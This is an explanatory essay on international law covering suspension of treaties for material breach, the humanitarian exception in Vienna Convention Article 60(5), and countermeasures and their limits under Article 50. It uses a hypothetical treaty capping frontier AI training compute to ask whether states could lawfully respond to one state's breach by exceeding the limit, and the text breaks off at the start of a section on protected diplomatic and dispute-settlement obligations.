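# Humanitarian treaty obligations, suspension for breach and countermeasures: could limits on frontier AI development be protected?

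## How states may respond when another state breaks a treaty

International law has no police force, and few of its courts can hear a case unless both states consent. When one state breaks a treaty, the others mostly have to enforce it themselves, and two bodies of law govern how they may do so. Under the law of treaties, they may suspend (pause) the treaty or, in some cases, terminate it. Under the law of state responsibility, a state injured by the breach may take countermeasures. This means it temporarily stops performing an obligation it owes the wrongdoer, in order to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance.

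The rules on suspending a treaty and the rules on countermeasures both make exceptions for certain humanitarian obligations, which states must keep performing whatever the other side does. The law of war has its own exceptions, which concern reprisals. The drafters had prisoners, civilians and other vulnerable people in mind, but if states one day agree to limit frontier AI development, the same exceptions will bear on whether the first violation frees everyone else to train larger systems too. A rule that forbids this would protect the limit. It may protect against suspension or against countermeasures, and protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other. Which responses the rule would have to block depends on what the ordinary rules on suspension and countermeasures allow.

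### The two texts and their legal standing

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on suspension. It entered into force on 27 January 1980 and, as a treaty, binds only its parties. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it.

The substance of the Convention's rules on termination and suspension would probably still govern an AI treaty that included the United States, though it is less certain that the exact time limits would. Custom, meaning the general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, binds even states that never joined a treaty codifying it. The International Court of Justice held that these rules codify custom in many respects in the *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a system of dams and locks on the Danube. The Convention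 did not directly apply in that case, because both sides had joined it only after concluding their dam treaty in 1977.

The rules on countermeasures come from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a body of 34 experts that advises the UN General Assembly on codifying international law, adopted in August 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals frequently cite them. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, which collects the Commission's commentary and later decisions, includes a typical example from 2002, in which the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization acknowledged that the Articles are not binding but relied on their proportionality rule as a recognised principle of customary international law.

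How much of the rest is custom remains in dispute. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), European and Chinese scholars in the Sino-European Expert Working Group agreed that countermeasures have a basis in customary law. Brazil was more doubtful in 2021. In a statement reproduced by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, it pointed to different views on whether there is enough practice to settle either the legality of countermeasures or their requirements. Dias (2024) takes a middle position in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. Most states accepted the right itself during the drafting, and those that objected mostly did so for policy reasons, such as that countermeasures favour the powerful. The main legal dispute is over the conditions. The United States accepted necessity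 and proportionality but called the others "far from clear".

### Suspension and termination for breach

In a hypothetical treaty, states A, B and C agree to train no AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP, and B then trains one with 10^25. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which developers generally train with the most FLOP. The example assumes that the treaty has no clause on breach or exit, and that no rule protects the limit from suspension or countermeasures.

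Article 60 of the Vienna Convention applies only to a material breach, which paragraph 3 defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to achieving the treaty's "object or purpose". The second test depends on the importance of the provision, and the text sets no minimum size for the violation. If B submits an annual report a week late, it has broken the treaty, but probably not materially. If it exceeds the training limit, it has broken the one provision that the treaty exists to secure. On a literal reading, even a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be a material breach, although A would have trouble persuading anyone to give up the treaty over it.

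If A and B were the only parties, paragraph 1, which covers bilateral treaties, would entitle the innocent party to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it.

C has done nothing wrong and still has a right to A's restraint, so paragraph 2 gives different powers to different parties.

A and C may suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, by unanimous agreement in which B has no vote. They may do this either in their relations with B alone, which leaves the limit in force between A and C, or for all parties. These are the widest powers in the paragraph and the only ones that include termination.

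If C will not agree, A needs a power it can use alone. A party "specially affected by the breach" may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. A might qualify if, say, B had trained its system for use against A's computer networks in particular. But this remedy is poorly suited to an AI limit. It suits a duty such as delivering goods, which a state can stop performing towards one treaty partner while still performing it towards another. If A suspended the treaty with B and then trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, it would still break its promise to C.

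The remaining power avoids this difficulty. It applies to treaties under which a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position with respect to further performance. Any innocent party may then suspend the operation of the treaty "with respect to itself", and so towards all the others, including C. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since each party gives up its weapons on the understanding that its rivals do the same. Lawyers call such obligations interdependent. If the AI limit is one of them, A may suspend it without C's consent and then lawfully train its own 10^25 FLOP system. A cannot terminate the treaty alone, and because the suspension is temporary, it must meanwhile do nothing that would prevent the treaty from coming back into operation.

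Several other provisions narrow or preserve these rights. Under Article 60(4), any clause on breach in the treaty itself keeps its effect, so A, B and C could have agreed on different rules. Under Article 60(5), paragraphs 1 to 3 do not apply to certain humanitarian provisions. Under Article 45, A can lose its right if it learns of B's run and then behaves as though the treaty were operating normally, because others may treat it as having acquiesced. Under Article 43, suspending a treaty does not release a state from a duty that exists independently of the treaty, for instance under custom. No customary limit on the size of AI training runs exists, so Article 43 would not preserve the limit in the example.

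### The notice procedure

Before ending or suspending the treaty, A must notify the other parties of what it proposes to do and why (Article 65), and must do so in writing (Article 67). It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If no party objects, A may go ahead by sending the others a formal instrument. If any party objects, including B, the parties must seek a solution by the peaceful means in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, any of them may start non-binding conciliation through the UN Secretary-General.

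In May 1992 Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending the Danube treaty, and the International Court of Justice held the termination premature. Article 65 did not formally bind either state in that case, but both accepted that it broadly reflects customary law, or at least a duty to act in good faith.

A computing cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second completes a training run of 10^25 operations in a million seconds, which is less than twelve days. B could finish its run, and several more, before A's three-month notice expired. A would no doubt plead special urgency, which the Convention does not define. As a modest fallback, Article 65(5) would still let A give notice in response if it stopped performing without notice and B later accused it of a violation. A could then still make its argument, but the late notice would not make its earlier conduct lawful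 if the argument failed.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure leaves the treaty unchanged, and the underlying obligation is "not suspended, still less terminated", according to the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*. The state that takes a countermeasure is still breaking its obligation, but the law excuses the breach for as long as the conditions for countermeasures are met.

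The right to take countermeasures belongs to an injured state. When an obligation is owed to a group of states, Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility treats a state as injured if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the states to which the obligation is owed. These tests are very close to those in Article 60(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures is unsettled. In 1978, for example, the United States banned trade with Uganda over the killing of Ugandans, without claiming any injury to itself. The International Law Commission reviewed this and similar episodes in *Countermeasures*, its commentary on Articles 49 to 54, found few examples of the practice, and left the question open.

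A state may take countermeasures only if another state has actually committed a wrongful act, and an honest belief that it has is not enough. If A retaliates against B for a training run that later turns out to have used 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit, A is the wrongdoer. Mexico had a related problem in 2008, when it defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The United States was not a party to the case, so the arbitrators had no jurisdiction to decide whether it had broken the law, and Mexico could not prove that there had been a wrongful act. A state also may not take countermeasures before a breach occurs. A could not retaliate against B for building a new data centre, however large, because a limit on training does not prohibit building one.

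Under Article 49, countermeasures may aim only to induce the wrongdoer to stop and make reparation, not to punish it. Finishing the training run does not by itself protect B, because the Commission's commentary allows countermeasures to secure reparation after the wrongful act has ended. A might instead want to shut the run down itself by remotely accessing B's cluster. Dias's paper for Chatham House argues that direct action of this sort can count as a countermeasure if it stays below the use of force and meets every other condition. This remains open to dispute, since the word "induce" in Article 49 does not obviously cover direct action.

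A countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach. A may respond to an illegal training run by grounding B's airlines in violation of an aviation agreement, or by withholding payments due under a loan. One practical reason the Commission gave for allowing this is that the injured state may be unable to respond in the same way, as could happen with a limit on AI training. If A owns no cluster large enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, permission to exceed the limit does not help it, but it can still put pressure on B through its airports and banks. Article 50 lists the obligations that a state may never withhold, whatever the provocation.

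The response must also be proportionate. Article 51 requires it to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. Tribunals have applied this test both loosely and strictly. In a dispute arbitrated in 1978, France had refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the west coast of the United States. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The American measure cost more than the French one, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate, because the dispute involved a principle that mattered to American aviation policy generally. In the Danube case, Hungary had abandoned its part of the works, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The Court found this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary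 of its fair share of a common resource. Proportionality therefore depends partly on the amount of harm and partly on the importance of the rights on each side. There is no formula for weighing an extra 9 × 10^24 FLOP against a number of cancelled flights.

Before taking countermeasures, A must call on B to stop its breach and make reparation, notify B of its decision to take them, and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets A skip the notice and the offer when it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. The demand to stop and make reparation is the best established of these steps, but Dias counts at least five states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, that would waive it for urgent responses to cyber operations. She also doubts that custom always requires notice and an offer to negotiate beforehand. A must stop its countermeasures if B has ceased its wrongful act and the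 dispute is before a court that can bind both states, unless B obstructs the proceedings. In any case, Article 53 requires A to end them once B has complied.

Because countermeasures are temporary, a state taking them must choose, as far as possible, measures that let it resume performance afterwards. A state that suspends landing rights can restore them in a day, but if it trains a model it had promised not to train, it is less clear what resuming performance would mean.

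Suppose A still wants to stop complying with the training limit itself. Its obligation to C is again an obstacle, because A owes the limit to C as well as B, and a countermeasure excuses a breach only as against the wrongdoer. C may suffer incidental harm from A's response without having a legal complaint, but if A breaks an obligation it owes to C, the countermeasure against B is no defence.

### Retorsion and belligerent reprisals

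A state needs no legal excuse for retorsion, which is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation, such as recalling an ambassador, ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo that no trade agreement forbids. State A could stop its companies from selling advanced chips to state B, provided that it had never promised to allow the sales. It would not have to prove a breach, give notice or keep its response in proportion. If A had promised B access to its chips in an agreement, the same export ban would need to be justified as a countermeasure.

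A belligerent reprisal is an act that would ordinarily violate the laws of war, but that a party to an armed conflict claims is justified as a response to violations by its enemy. Older writers also used "reprisal" for peacetime responses, including forcible ones. The Commission's commentary now reserves the word for armed conflict and limits countermeasures to those that do not involve force. B's training run would not give A the right to a belligerent reprisal, because it is neither an act of war nor a violation of the laws of war.

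| Response | Who may act | Against what | For how long | Effect on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or termination under Article 60 | The other party to a bilateral treaty; under a multilateral one, all other parties together, a specially affected party, or any innocent party whose position the breach radically changes | The treaty that the wrongdoer has materially breached | Suspension lasts until the treaty resumes; termination is permanent | Obligations cease to operate, between some parties or all |
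| Countermeasure | An injured state; the position of others is unsettled | Obligations that it owes the wrongdoer, under the same treaty or another, apart from protected ones | Until the wrongdoer stops and makes reparation | None: the obligation stays in force and the law excuses its breach |
| Retorsion | Any state | Favours and contacts that it is free to withdraw | As long as it chooses | None |
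| Belligerent reprisal | A party to an armed conflict | An enemy that has violated the laws of war, apart from protected persons and objects | Until the enemy complies | None: the laws of war stay in force and the actor claims a justification |

A could combine these responses. It could halt its chip sales on the day it learned of B's run, demand that B stop, and ground B's airlines soon afterwards if the demand failed. Meanwhile it could send its notice under Article 65 and wait the three months. Suspension is the slowest response, and an objection from B would delay it further, but it is the only one that could free A from the training limit towards C as well as B.

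## Article 60(5): provisions that survive another party's breach

Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention keeps some treaty provisions in force however badly another party violates them. Paragraphs 1 to 3 of the article do not apply to "provisions relating to the protection of the human person" in "treaties of a humanitarian character", particularly provisions that prohibit reprisals against the people such treaties protect. The quotations are from the copy of the Convention reproduced by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that advises its members on international law.

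Paragraphs 1 to 3 define material breach and contain every power to suspend or terminate that Article 60 grants. Where paragraph 5 disapplies them, even a unanimous agreement among the innocent parties cannot suspend the protected provision on the ground of breach. Paragraph 5 therefore protects the provision from suspension and termination for breach, but it does not affect most of the other ways a state can escape a treaty obligation.

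Suppose that states A and B are at war, that both are parties to the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 on prisoners of war, and that B starves the soldiers it has captured from A. This is a material breach that specially affects A. Under paragraph 2 alone, A could suspend the Convention in its relations with B and stop feeding the soldiers it has captured from B. The suspension would harm prisoners who had no say in how B runs its camps. Paragraph 5 rules it out, so A must keep feeding them.

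### One test for the provision and one for the treaty

A clause qualifies under Article 60(5) only if it relates to the protection of the human person and the treaty that contains it has a humanitarian character.

The first test applies to each provision separately, so one treaty can contain both protected and unprotected provisions. The Third Geneva Convention requires its parties to treat prisoners humanely and to send one another their official translations of the text. The duty of humane treatment clearly falls under paragraph 5, but failing to send a translation would do prisoners little harm. Since Article 60 lets states suspend a treaty "in whole or in part", A could in principle lawfully respond to B's breach by suspending only the translation duty, though this would be a weak response.

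Many clauses fall between these two. The same Convention gives delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross the right to visit prison camps. Visits do not protect prisoners directly, but prisoners whom outsiders see regularly are probably safer. The words "relating to" favour including such a clause because they are broader than "protecting". On a stricter reading, only clauses that confer a protection directly would count, which would exclude inspection, reporting and training. The wider reading seems better for prisoners, since a right to humane treatment is worth less if the other side can lawfully keep inspectors out. But the wider reading needs a limit, or every clause in a humanitarian treaty would qualify and the first half of the sentence would have no function.

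The second test excludes protective clauses in treaties about something else. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963, the police must tell an arrested foreigner without delay of the right to contact a consulate. The International Court of Justice held in *LaGrand* (2001) that this clause gives rights to the individual as well as to the state, and it can matter a great deal to a foreigner facing a death sentence. But the treaty as a whole regulates the work of consuls, and its preamble states that consular privileges are not meant to benefit individuals, so paragraph 5, read literally, does not cover the clause.

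That result looks arbitrary to the prisoner, since the same promise would pass if it were in a different treaty. But the second test has a purpose, because trade, aviation and border treaties often contain a clause or two about human welfare. Without the test, those clauses would survive a breach that ended the rest of the treaty, and they could permanently bind a state after the other party had abandoned the agreement.

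The Vienna Convention does not define "humanitarian character". A treaty devoted to the wounded, prisoners or refugees clearly qualifies, but many treaties, including several weapons bans, mix a humanitarian purpose with another. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018), a student essay on Article 60, proposes looking first at such a treaty's preamble and context and then, if they do not settle the matter, at what its drafters intended. The preamble and context at least give the parties a text to argue over, but intent is a much looser test, because the drafters of almost any treaty can say afterwards that they meant to spare people suffering.

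The words "in particular" introduce an example, so Article 60(5) covers more than the bans on reprisals that follow them. The drafters still had good reason to single out these bans. A ban on reprisals only matters after the other side has violated the rules, so allowing the injured state to suspend it because of that violation would remove the ban just when it was needed.

The history of Article 60(5) makes it hard to limit "treaties of a humanitarian character" to treaties about armed conflict and perhaps a few closely related ones. Some lawyers could still read the phrase that narrowly, because a general phrase may be read in light of the example attached to it. The example here is the prohibition of reprisals against protected persons, which is language from the Geneva Conventions.

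### The Swiss amendment

The idea behind paragraph 5 goes back at least to the 1950s, when the British jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, then preparing the International Law Commission's draft on treaties, divided treaty obligations into three kinds. Reciprocal obligations are exchanges of benefits between pairs of states. Interdependent obligations bind each party only on condition that all the others take part. Integral obligations bind each party whatever the others do. Fitzmaurice described their force as "self-existent, absolute and inherent for each party", and his example was the Genocide Convention of 1948. He proposed that a sufficiently grave breach could release the other parties from the first two kinds of obligation but not from the third.

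His successor Humphrey Waldock reworked the scheme in 1963 and changed "fundamental" breach to "material" breach because he thought the older word set too high a threshold. The Commission's draft article, then numbered 57, had four paragraphs when it went to the Vienna conference, and it contained no exception for integral or humanitarian obligations.

At the Vienna conference on the law of treaties, Switzerland raised the issue of provisions that should survive another party's breach. The Swiss government had convened the conference that produced the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and is their depositary, the official keeper of the treaties. References to the official records in *The Vienna Convention of 1969 on the Law of Treaties* (Daniel, 1972) show that Rudolf Bindschedler, legal adviser to the Swiss foreign ministry, raised the issue at the first session in 1968. According to Chatinakrob,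 Bindschedler's examples were the Geneva Conventions and the treaties on refugees, slavery and genocide, and he added "the protection of human rights in general". Of these, only the Geneva Conventions are about armed conflict in the strict sense, so the conference knew that Switzerland wanted to protect more than those conventions.

The formal amendment followed on 9 May 1969, and the United Nations' *Proposals and Amendments submitted to the Plenary Conference* (1969) reproduces it. It is nearly identical to the final text, with one substantive difference. The Swiss draft disapplied "the foregoing paragraphs", which would have included paragraph 4, which preserves any clause on breach in the treaty itself. The final version disapplies only paragraphs 1 to 3, so if a humanitarian treaty expressly let its parties suspend certain provisions after a breach, paragraph 5 would not prevent them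 from doing so.

At the second session Costa Rica, Denmark, Brazil, Israel, Finland, Italy and El Salvador supported the exception. The Greek delegate, Eustathiades, connected it with general international law, of which many humanitarian rules already form part. Paragraph 5 adds little for those rules, because under Article 43 a state that suspends a treaty must still obey any custom with the same content. But humanitarian treaties also contain many detailed rules that custom may lack. The Third Geneva Convention, for instance, requires a canteen in every prisoner-of-war camp. If a state could suspend the Convention, custom would still require it to treat its prisoners humanely, but it might well be free to close the canteens.

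The best objection came from Tanzania. Its delegate, Seaton, pointed out that a state that violated a humanitarian treaty would know that the other parties had to keep applying the treaty to that state's nationals. It might then believe itself safe from any sanction and be more willing to commit the violation. In the earlier example, B can starve A's soldiers knowing that A will keep feeding B's.

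Chatinakrob answers that the real purpose of the paragraph is to keep states performing their humanitarian obligations when others do not. This restates the aim but does not address Seaton's worry about incentives. A better answer is that paragraph 5 removes only one sanction. Without starving anyone, A can still suspend a trade agreement with B if B has materially breached that agreement too, take countermeasures that do not affect the prisoners, bring a claim where a court has jurisdiction, and prosecute the responsible officers if it captures them.

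The objection is still partly right. If B's government cares about little besides its captured soldiers, the threat to treat them in kind may be the only one that influences it, and paragraph 5 forbids A to carry out that threat under the treaty. How much influence A loses therefore depends on B's government. A government that starves prisoners may not care much about its own soldiers in captivity, and then the threat would have achieved nothing anyway. The conference accepted the risk and adopted the paragraph.

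When diplomats drew up a second Vienna Convention in 1986, for treaties involving international organisations, they kept the wording of paragraph 5.

### The International Court and later practice

The International Court of Justice mentioned the new exception a little over two years after the conference adopted it. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate and had extended apartheid to it. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate at an end. South Africa replied that nothing in the mandate allowed anyone to revoke it.

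In its 1971 advisory opinion, the Court rejected this argument. It held that every treaty is presumed to include a right to terminate for breach, even if the treaty does not mention one. Citing Article 60(5), it made an exception for provisions protecting the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. It then treated the General Assembly's resolution as the exercise of a right to end a relationship after deliberate and persistent violations. Fitzmaurice, by then a judge of the Court, dissented, partly on the ground that South Africa had denied that an obligation existed, which is different from repudiating one.

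The Vienna Convention was not yet in force when the Court gave its opinion, so the Court could apply the rules on breach only as existing custom. Its mention of the exception is therefore some evidence that paragraph 5 is custom too. The evidence is not very strong, because the conference had written the paragraph as recently as 1969 and the Court did not need the exception to reach its result.

The facts of the case do not fit easily with a broad reading of the humanitarian exception. The mandate itself had a humanitarian purpose, since it obliged South Africa to promote the well-being of the territory's inhabitants, yet the Court accepted that the UN could terminate it for breach. One way to reconcile the two is that ending the mandate took power away from the state that was abusing the inhabitants, whereas suspending the Geneva Conventions would take protection away from the people they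 cover.

The Court returned to the subject when it set out what other states had to do about South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. They had to stop applying treaties with South Africa about Namibia if those treaties involved active cooperation between governments. The Court made an exception for general conventions "such as those of a humanitarian character", whose non-performance might harm the people of Namibia. This second passage concerned the duty not to recognise an illegal regime, so it is not a ruling on breach, but it shares paragraph 5's rationale that the people a treaty protects should not suffer for a government's wrong.

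The rule's status as custom matters in practice because the Vienna Convention, under its Article 4, governs only treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. The Genocide Convention (1948), the Geneva Conventions (1949) and the Refugee Convention (1951), which are Bindschedler's model cases, are all too old for Article 60(5) to apply directly, so a state that wants to rely on it for any of them must argue from custom. A state must also argue from custom for any treaty, whatever its date, in relations with a state that is not party to the Vienna Convention. The United Nations counted 116 parties in 2025, and the United States was not among them.

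The Court came close to the subject again in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention. Yugoslavia filed counter-claims in 1997 that accused Bosnia of genocide against Serbs, and Bosnia asked the Court to dismiss them as irrelevant to its own claim. In an order of 17 December 1997, the Court let the counter-claims proceed, but it agreed with both sides that one breach of the Convention could never "serve as an excuse for another". Yugoslavia later withdrew the counter-claims, so the Court never ruled on their substance.

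The sentence is often cited as authority that states owe integral obligations regardless of what others do, and it supports that. It is less direct authority on Article 60(5). Nobody in the case contended that either party had suspended the Genocide Convention, and the Court was endorsing a point on which both parties agreed. The Court also spoke of an excuse, which is a concept from the law of state responsibility rather than the law of treaties.

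Individual defendants have made the same argument in criminal courts. In the *Kupreškić* case (2000), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Bosnian Croats for an attack on the Muslim inhabitants of the village of Ahmići. Defence lawyers tried to introduce evidence of atrocities by the other side. The judges held that such atrocities were no defence, because humanitarian law does not depend on reciprocity.

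No judgment of the International Court appears to have depended on paragraph 5 since then, including in the genocide and occupation cases it has heard from 2024 to 2026. This is probably because states that violate humanitarian treaties seldom claim to have suspended them. They deny the facts, or argue that the treaty means something else or does not apply to the conflict. In a February 2002 memorandum, for example, President George W. Bush claimed the power under the US Constitution to suspend the Geneva Conventions between the United States and Afghanistan, but declined to use it. He instead denied prisoner-of-war status to captured Taliban fighters by interpreting the Third Convention, and a rule against suspension does little to help in a dispute over who is entitled to protection.

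### Are human rights treaties covered?

Lawyers disagree about whether human rights treaties, which protect people from their own governments in peace as well as in war, count as "humanitarian". The question is part of an older argument over whether some treaties need their own rules. *Concept of the Human Rights Treaty in International Law* traces that argument back at least to 1930, when the British lawyer Arnold McNair urged his colleagues to give up the traditional view that one set of rules fits every treaty.

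The case for including human rights treaties starts with the text, because "the protection of the human person" describes a ban on torture at least as well as a rule about prison canteens. The preamble of the Vienna Convention also refers to universal respect for human rights, and Bindschedler named human rights in general among his examples. His remark is not conclusive, since Chatinakrob also reports a debate over whether the Swiss proposal stretched the word "humanitarian" too far, and a conference can vote for a text without adopting everything its sponsor said about it.

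The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave a further reason in two advisory opinions, in 1982 and 1983. It held that human rights treaties protect individuals of every nationality, including against their own state, and are not a "reciprocal exchange of rights for the mutual benefit of the contracting states". If that is right, suspending such a treaty makes no sense as a sanction for breach. If state B tortures its citizens and state A responds by suspending its own ban on torture, A removes a protection from its own population without depriving B of anything.

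Both opinions arose from disputes over reservations, the statements by which a state excludes part of a treaty when it joins. Neither dealt with a government that wanted to suspend the American Convention on Human Rights because another had broken it. The opinions explain why human rights treaties resemble those Bindschedler had in mind, but they do not decide whether Article 60(5) covers human rights treaties.

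Critics can point to the International Law Commission's later list of obligations that countermeasures may not affect, which puts fundamental human rights in one item and humanitarian obligations prohibiting reprisals in another. If "humanitarian" already included human rights, the separate item would seem unnecessary. Chatinakrob argues instead that the Commission was stating more clearly what the earlier text had meant. Neither inference is very persuasive, because the Commission wrote its list in 2001, three decades after the Vienna conference, for a different body of law and in different words.

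In their 2011 commentary on Article 60, Bruno Simma and Christian Tams make much of the dispute unnecessary by arguing that parties normally have no right to suspend human rights treaties that set common standards, even without paragraph 5. If state B tortures its own citizens, the breach does not specially affect state A, whose nationals are not involved. Nor does it radically change A's position, because A can refrain from torture whether or not B does. A therefore cannot suspend the treaty alone under paragraph 2, so paragraph 5 is not needed to prevent it. Chatinakrob links the same reasoning about reciprocity to work by René Provost in 1994 and by Egon Schwelb in 1967, before paragraph 5 existed.

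On this analysis, paragraph 5 matters mainly in the law of war. Simma and Tams observe that states perform many humanitarian obligations in pairs, as when A holds B's soldiers while B holds A's. Mistreatment by one side specially affects the other, so the ordinary rules would permit suspension if paragraph 5 did not prevent it.

The answer still matters for human rights treaties in three situations. All the other parties might unanimously agree to suspend the treaty towards the violator. A breach might single out one party, as when B tortures A's nationals. Or the treaty might be bilateral, so that paragraph 1 would release the innocent party without further condition. In each situation, the better view is that paragraph 5 would prevent a state from suspending a core protection such as the ban on torture. The text readily covers such a protection, and the reason for paragraph 5 applies just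 as strongly.

The answer is less clear for borderline rights, such as the right to own property, which Simma and Tams discuss in their commentary. A general human rights treaty may protect property as something that every person needs, but an investment treaty protects the property of the other party's nationals as part of a reciprocal bargain. Although the right is similar in both, it fails the second test in the investment treaty because that treaty as a whole exists to encourage commerce. Chatinakrob looks instead at the aim of the particular right and reaches a similar conclusion, treating foreigners' property as a matter between states.

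### Ways out that remain

Article 60(5) disapplies only the first three paragraphs of Article 60. A state that wants to leave a humanitarian treaty because another party breached it may still be able to do so under a different rule.

The simplest way out of a treaty is an exit clause. Article 54 lets a state withdraw in conformity with the treaty's own provisions, and Article 60(5) does not affect this. Humanitarian treaties commonly have such clauses. A party can denounce the Geneva Conventions on one year's notice, but the drafters of 1949 anticipated that a state might want to leave during a war. If a party is at war when it gives notice, the denunciation does not take effect until peace has been concluded and the release and repatriation of protected persons is over. So A could not use the exit clause to escape its duty to feed B's captured soldiers before sending them home.

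A party can leave the Genocide Convention only at the end of a fixed period. The first period ran for ten years from 12 January 1951, when the convention entered into force, and each later period lasts five years. A party that wants to leave must give notice at least six months before the current period ends. After January 2026, the next opportunity is January 2031. Leaving would achieve very little, because the ban on genocide binds every state under customary law and is a peremptory norm, meaning one from which no state may depart. The wording of the exit clause matters much more in a treaty whose obligations have no counterpart in customary law.

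If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party that may withdraw must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that the country could not leave without the consent of all the other parties. Soon afterwards, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, concluded that the Covenant's nature did not imply a right to withdraw.

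All the parties to a treaty, including the violator, may also agree to terminate or suspend it, whether or not it is humanitarian. Two parties may agree to suspend a multilateral treaty between themselves alone, but under Article 58 the suspension must not affect the other parties' rights and must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An agreement between A and B to stop feeding each other's prisoners would fail the second condition.

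State A might also argue that state B's breach is a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. A party may not rely on a change that results from its own breach, but the article does not stop A from relying on B's. If B's violations were so extensive that the treaty no longer had any practical effect, A could argue that B's compliance had been an essential basis of A's consent to the treaty. If that argument succeeded, A could use Article 62 to escape provisions that paragraph 5 protects from termination or suspension under Article 60.

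An argument under Article 62 is unlikely to succeed, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. States generally know when they conclude a treaty that a party may break it, and they often include clauses on inspection and disputes for that reason. B's conduct also leaves A's burden unchanged, since A owes B's soldiers the same number of meals even after B stops serving the meals it owes. In the Danube dam case, the International Court rejected Hungary's use of this plea and held that the stability of treaties requires states to confine it to exceptional cases.

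Impossibility under Article 61 is narrower still. It requires the permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable for performing the treaty. If two states had agreed to shelter refugees on a particular island and the island sank, they could terminate the agreement. If a storm made the island uninhabitable for a season, they could only suspend it. A breach by another party rarely destroys such an object, and expense or political difficulty does not make performance impossible.

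The largest gap in paragraph 5 concerns countermeasures, which excuse a breach without suspending the treaty. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves all questions of state responsibility open, so paragraph 5 cannot by itself defeat that excuse. If A stopped feeding B's captured soldiers and called this a countermeasure, B would have to rely on the law of state responsibility or on the Third Geneva Convention's own ban on reprisals.

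## Article 50: obligations that countermeasures may not affect

If state A stops feeding the soldiers it has captured from state B and calls this a countermeasure, B can object under Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility. Under paragraph 1, countermeasures "shall not affect" the duty not to threaten or use force, obligations that protect fundamental human rights, humanitarian obligations "prohibiting reprisals", or other obligations under peremptory norms. Under paragraph 2, a state taking countermeasures must still follow any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the wrongdoer, and must respect the inviolability of diplomats, consuls and their premises and papers.

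The gravity of B's breach makes no difference. In *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission called these obligations "sacrosanct" so far as the law of countermeasures is concerned. The Articles do not deal with a state's right to suspend a treaty for material breach, which the general commentary in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) leaves to the law of treaties. Article 50 therefore blocks countermeasures but not suspension, the reverse of Article 60(5).

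### The four classes in paragraph 1

The ban on forcible countermeasures follows from the UN Charter. The Commission also relied on a 1970 declaration in which the General Assembly proclaimed a duty to refrain from reprisals involving force. In 2007, an arbitral tribunal applied the rule in a maritime dispute between Guyana and Suriname. Suriname's navy had ordered an oil rig out of disputed waters, which the tribunal considered a threat of force. Suriname argued that it was responding to Guyana's wrongdoing, but the tribunal rejected the argument because countermeasures may not involve force.

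For human rights, the Commission first cited authorities older than the modern treaties, including the *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1928, which concerned German attacks on Portuguese Angola. The tribunal held that the requirements of humanity limit what a state may do in reprisal. Human rights treaties concluded since 1945 list rights, such as the right not to be tortured, that a government may not set aside even in war or another public emergency. The Commission cited these lists as support but did not adopt them as a definition, so which rights are "fundamental" remains open to argument.

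A July draft of the commentary by the International Law Commission (2001) gave the more practical reason that violating human rights in return would be very unlikely to make the wrongdoer comply. The draft also warned that if states could respond only in kind, the rule would "place a premium on outrages", since a government willing to commit them would face states unwilling to do the same. This was a further reason for letting states respond by not performing unrelated obligations.

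The humanitarian obligations in Article 50 reflect a ban on reprisals against individuals, which the Commission found was very widely accepted. The Commission cited the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, each of which bars reprisals against particular groups of people.

The last class is included because two states cannot set aside a peremptory norm even by agreement, and so one state cannot do it alone. The word "other" leaves room for peremptory norms that states may recognise later. The Commission added that the human rights and humanitarian classes "stand on their own", which means that an obligation can qualify under either without being peremptory. This considerably widens the protection, because very few rules have peremptory status.

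### Courts and embassies

Paragraph 2 protects two obligations because they preserve the means by which the states can resolve their dispute.

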